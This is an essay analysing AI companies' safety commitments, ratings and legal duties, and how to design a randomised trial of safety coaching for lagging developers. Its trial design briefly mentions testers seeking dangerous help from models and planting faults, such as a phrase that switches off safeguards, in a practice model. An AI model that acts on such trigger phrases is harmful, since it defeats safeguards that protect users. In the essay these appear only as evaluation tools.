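Companies made an earlier set of promises to the White House in three rounds, which allows a comparison of early and late signatories. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024.

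| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

Early signatories did better, as did those in the electricity industry's Climate Challenge. Preparation time explains little of the gap between the first two groups, since both had more than 15 months. (Apple had five.) Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's businesses better. Several companies in the second group mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, hardly applies to them. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that promise.

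Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other companies 40.7%. This nearly repeats the comparison between early and later signatories, because the Forum's six members are the July 2023 signatories without Inflection. Inflection never joined the Forum and scored 36.7%, level with the weakest companies in the second group. So signing early did not guarantee a good score, though Inflection is unusual because Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. Forum members also got some credit for membership itself, because one scoring criterion was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks.

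OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, but nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the scores can't show whether signing changed anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months, listing what they have done for each commitment and what they changed because of it.

### Have the ratings improved?

Independent ratings give little sign that laggards are catching up. Between its December 2025 and July 2026 editions, the Future of Life Institute raised one company's grade and lowered four:

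| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |

Part of this may come from changes in the measure. The institute added two indicators, on major incidents and on military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. This was also the first time xAI didn't answer the survey, so the graders had less information.

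Meta is the only laggard that has clearly improved. It failed in the first edition, in 2024, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. It joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, so peers may have helped. But the reviewers noticed that its attitude to risk changed after a leadership reshuffle, which could also explain the improvement.

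A second rating, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures how much developers disclose about their models. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Stanford, 2025), but the two figures are not comparable because the researchers had rewritten the criteria. The 2025 scores still show how firms differ. The researchers concluded that a company's transparency depended mainly on how much the company prioritised it, and less on industry-wide incentives.

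### What the law required, and when

Two legal duties may explain some of these changes.

The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Mistral may therefore have written a framework that the public can't see.

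California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework, and to review it at least once a year (Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025)). A developer counts as large if it trains models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue of $500 million (Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025)). A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework.

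| Change | Date | Legal duty at the time |
|---|---|---|
| First three frameworks | September 2023 to May 2024 | none |
| Nine more frameworks | by March 2025 | none, though the EU had passed its AI Act |
| xAI and Google DeepMind loosen some commitments | August and September 2025 | EU |
| Anthropic adds a separate framework for legal compliance | December 2025 | EU, with California's a month away |
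| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | February 2026 | EU and California |
| Five leading developers have updated frameworks, fuller than before | by June 2026 | EU and California |

The first twelve frameworks all came before any legal duty took effect, so no such duty can have directly caused them, though some companies may have been preparing for one. The EU published its AI Act in July 2024, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 that year, but the governor vetoed it. The bill that succeeded SB 1047 was less strict, and is "very light-touch" according to the state assembly's analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025)).

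SB 53 probably caused some of the later additions. It protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" and requires an anonymous channel for such reports. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was writing a procedure for anonymous reports, and its description of the procedure uses the same phrase. If a peer programme had been coaching Meta at the time, the change could easily have been credited to the programme instead of the law.

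But the law hasn't stopped companies from weakening their promises. It may encourage vagueness, since a company is less likely to break a promise to act "as appropriate". The law can't fully explain the weakening, though, because xAI loosened its framework before the governor signed SB 53.

### Other ways that practices spread

Developers could copy the early frameworks because they were public, and METR offers example drafts and help to any developer that wants them (METR's *Published company policies*). But Anthropic's framework had been available since September 2023, and most developers waited until the Seoul deadline was close before publishing their own. This suggests that the lack of a reason to publish held them back more than the lack of a model to copy.

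**Industry bodies** may have helped companies draft their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum published guidance on what a framework should contain, and all six of its members have one, but so do six companies outside it. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, members' frameworks scored 24% on average and the others 14%. However, Anthropic and OpenAI, both members, account for most of that gap, and they wrote their first frameworks before the Forum published any such guidance.

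**Ratings** give companies a reason to care how they compare. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says its index is "already having an impact in internal discussions", though he has an obvious interest in believing this (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safeguards. A company that rejects the index won't feel much pressure from it.

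Customers may lead developers to focus on the risks that affect those customers. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and its framework concentrates on problems such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. A bank buying a chatbot has more reason to ask about these problems than about whether the model could help someone make a biological virus.

Safety practices that spread through staff moves are the hardest to trace. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so the two companies' policies may be alike partly because their staff once worked together. A researcher could check whether a developer's tests come to resemble those of the companies it hires from, but would have to separate the new employee's influence from that of the manager who decided to hire a safety expert.

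The timing best fits the explanation that safety practices spread because firms had publicly promised to adopt them by a set date and had examples to copy. Even so, Mistral and the Chinese signatories missed the deadline, with no obvious consequences. Because these influences overlapped, nobody can tell from the record alone how much each contributed.

### How to test a coaching cohort

A trial could separate the effect of coaching from these other influences. If leading developers offered to coach six laggards and all six agreed, the organisers would do three things.

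1. **Fix the outcomes in advance.** They publish the measure that will decide whether coaching worked, and the date on which they will take it, before anyone gets any coaching. Otherwise they could measure ten things and report the one that improved. They also promise to keep measuring firms that drop out.
2. **Have outsiders do the testing.** Independent testers measure every firm before and after, without knowing which firms have had coaching. The coaches don't see the test questions, so they can't teach to the test.
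3. **Admit firms in random order.** A lottery picks three firms for coaching this year. The other three get it next year, which gives them a reason to cooperate in the meantime.

Measuring a programme's effect by scoring firms' safety frameworks would mainly reward better drafting. Testers could instead try to get dangerous help from each firm's newest model and record how often they succeed. To measure a firm's skill at testing, they could hide 20 faults in a practice model, such as a phrase that switches off its safeguards, and count how many the firm finds in two weeks.

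The outcome also needs a clear scoring rule. Even with yes-or-no questions, the two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers.

### Why the number of firms matters

Suppose the six firms improve as follows between the first test and the second:

| Firm | Coached this year? | Extra faults found |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 9 |
| B | yes | 8 |
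| C | yes | 5 |
| D | no | 4 |
| E | no | 2 |
| F | no | 1 |

Coached firms improved by 7.3 faults on average and the others by 2.3, a gap of 5. But the lottery might by chance have picked the three firms that would have improved most anyway.

To find out how likely that is, assume that coaching did nothing. Each firm would then have improved by the same amount whichever group it was in. There are 20 ways to choose three firms out of six:

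6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

The analyst works out the gap for each of the 20 possible draws. Choosing A, B and C gives the largest gap, so if coaching did nothing, the chance of a result this good is 1 in 20, or 0.05. This is the one-sided p-value, and no result from this trial could make it any smaller. If coaching had tripled the three firms' scores, the p-value would still be 0.05. (A two-sided test, which also allows for coaching doing harm, could not get below 0.10.)

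Researchers commonly require a p-value of 0.05 or less, and a trial with six firms can meet that threshold only if every coached firm improves more than every uncoached one. If firm D had found six extra faults instead of four, the draw of A, B and D would have given a larger gap than the real draw. The p-value would have doubled to 0.10, although the coached firms would still be 4.3 faults ahead on average. The p-value could also rise above 0.05 if one coached firm ignored its coach.

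A few more firms make a big difference:

| Firms | Coached first | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

With ten firms, the real draw passes if its gap is among the 12 largest of the 252 possible draws; it no longer has to be the largest. Coaching can therefore fail at one firm and the trial may still detect its effect on the rest.

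Pairing similar firms and coaching one from each pair raises the smallest p-value a small trial can produce. With three pairs, there are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose which firms are coached, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.125. Admitting the six firms one at a time lowers it, because there are 720 possible orders. But this would take much longer, coaching would have to show results before the next firm started, and the firms would lose the benefit of learning as a group.

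### Why testing more models doesn't help much

Testing many models from each firm does not make up for the shortage of firms. A hundred models from each of six firms would give 600 results, but the lottery would still have only 20 possible outcomes, because all of a firm's models go into the same group.

A firm's models also share staff and often training data, and a new head of safety may improve all of them at once. Testing more models gives a more accurate picture of the firm, but doesn't show how it would have done without coaching.

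The arithmetic shows how quickly the benefit runs out. Suppose that testers score the change in each model's safety in points, that firms differ from one another with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that models from the same firm differ with a standard deviation of 6. With n firms in each group and m models from each firm, the standard error of the gap between the groups is

√[(2/n) × (4² + 6²/m)]

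| Firms in each group | Models per firm | Models tested | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 600 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 40 | 3.2 |

Forty models from ten firms give a slightly more precise estimate than 600 models from six firms. An analyst who treated the 600 models as if each had been entered in the lottery separately would calculate a standard error of only 0.6, and might report a chance difference as a success.

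### When uncoached firms learn too

A trial can also understate the effect of coaching if the lessons spread to the waiting firms. Suppose that firms would improve by 2 points without any programme and by 12 with coaching, so the real effect is 10 points. If the waiting firms pick up some of the lessons and improve by 8, the trial shows an effect of only 4. If they pick up all of the lessons, they also improve by 12, and the trial shows no effect even though the programme has helped every firm.

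The lessons could reach them by any of the usual routes. A coached firm might publish its new test, or one of its engineers might take a job at a waiting firm. (A new law is less of a problem. If it raises every firm by 5 points, the gap between the groups stays the same.)

It would be wrong for the organisers to withhold an urgent safety warning until the second group has had its turn, even if doing so made the experiment cleaner. If a coached firm discovers an attack that works on everyone's models, the organisers should tell everyone. They could share all such warnings and ration only the hands-on help, such as an engineer's visits. The trial would then measure what coaching adds to ordinary information sharing, which a leading developer needs to know before it lends its engineers.

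The organisers could estimate how much has leaked by asking each waiting firm what it has changed and where it got the idea, and by tracking similar developers outside the trial. If waiting firms improve much faster than those outsiders, that suggests leakage, although firms that volunteer may be keener to improve anyway. Conversely, a waiting firm might put off its own improvements until its coach arrives, which would make coaching look better than it is.

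### Finding enough firms

Six of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index were graded D+ or lower. Four of these didn't answer its survey, so they may not welcome outside testers or a rival's engineers. Three are Chinese, so export controls and mutual distrust are further obstacles.

To reach ten firms, the organisers would probably have to include smaller developers such as Cohere, Naver and Magic, or signatories of the Seoul commitments that never published a framework. Such firms may have more to learn, so coaching would suit them well, but the result might not apply to a company the size of Meta.

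A programme could also start with six firms and run a second trial a year later with six others, using the same outcome measure and a new lottery. Together the two lotteries have 20 × 20 = 400 possible results, so the smallest possible p-value for the combined trial is 0.0025. The organisers would have to commit to both rounds at the start, because stopping after a lucky first year would bring back the problem of choosing the result they liked.
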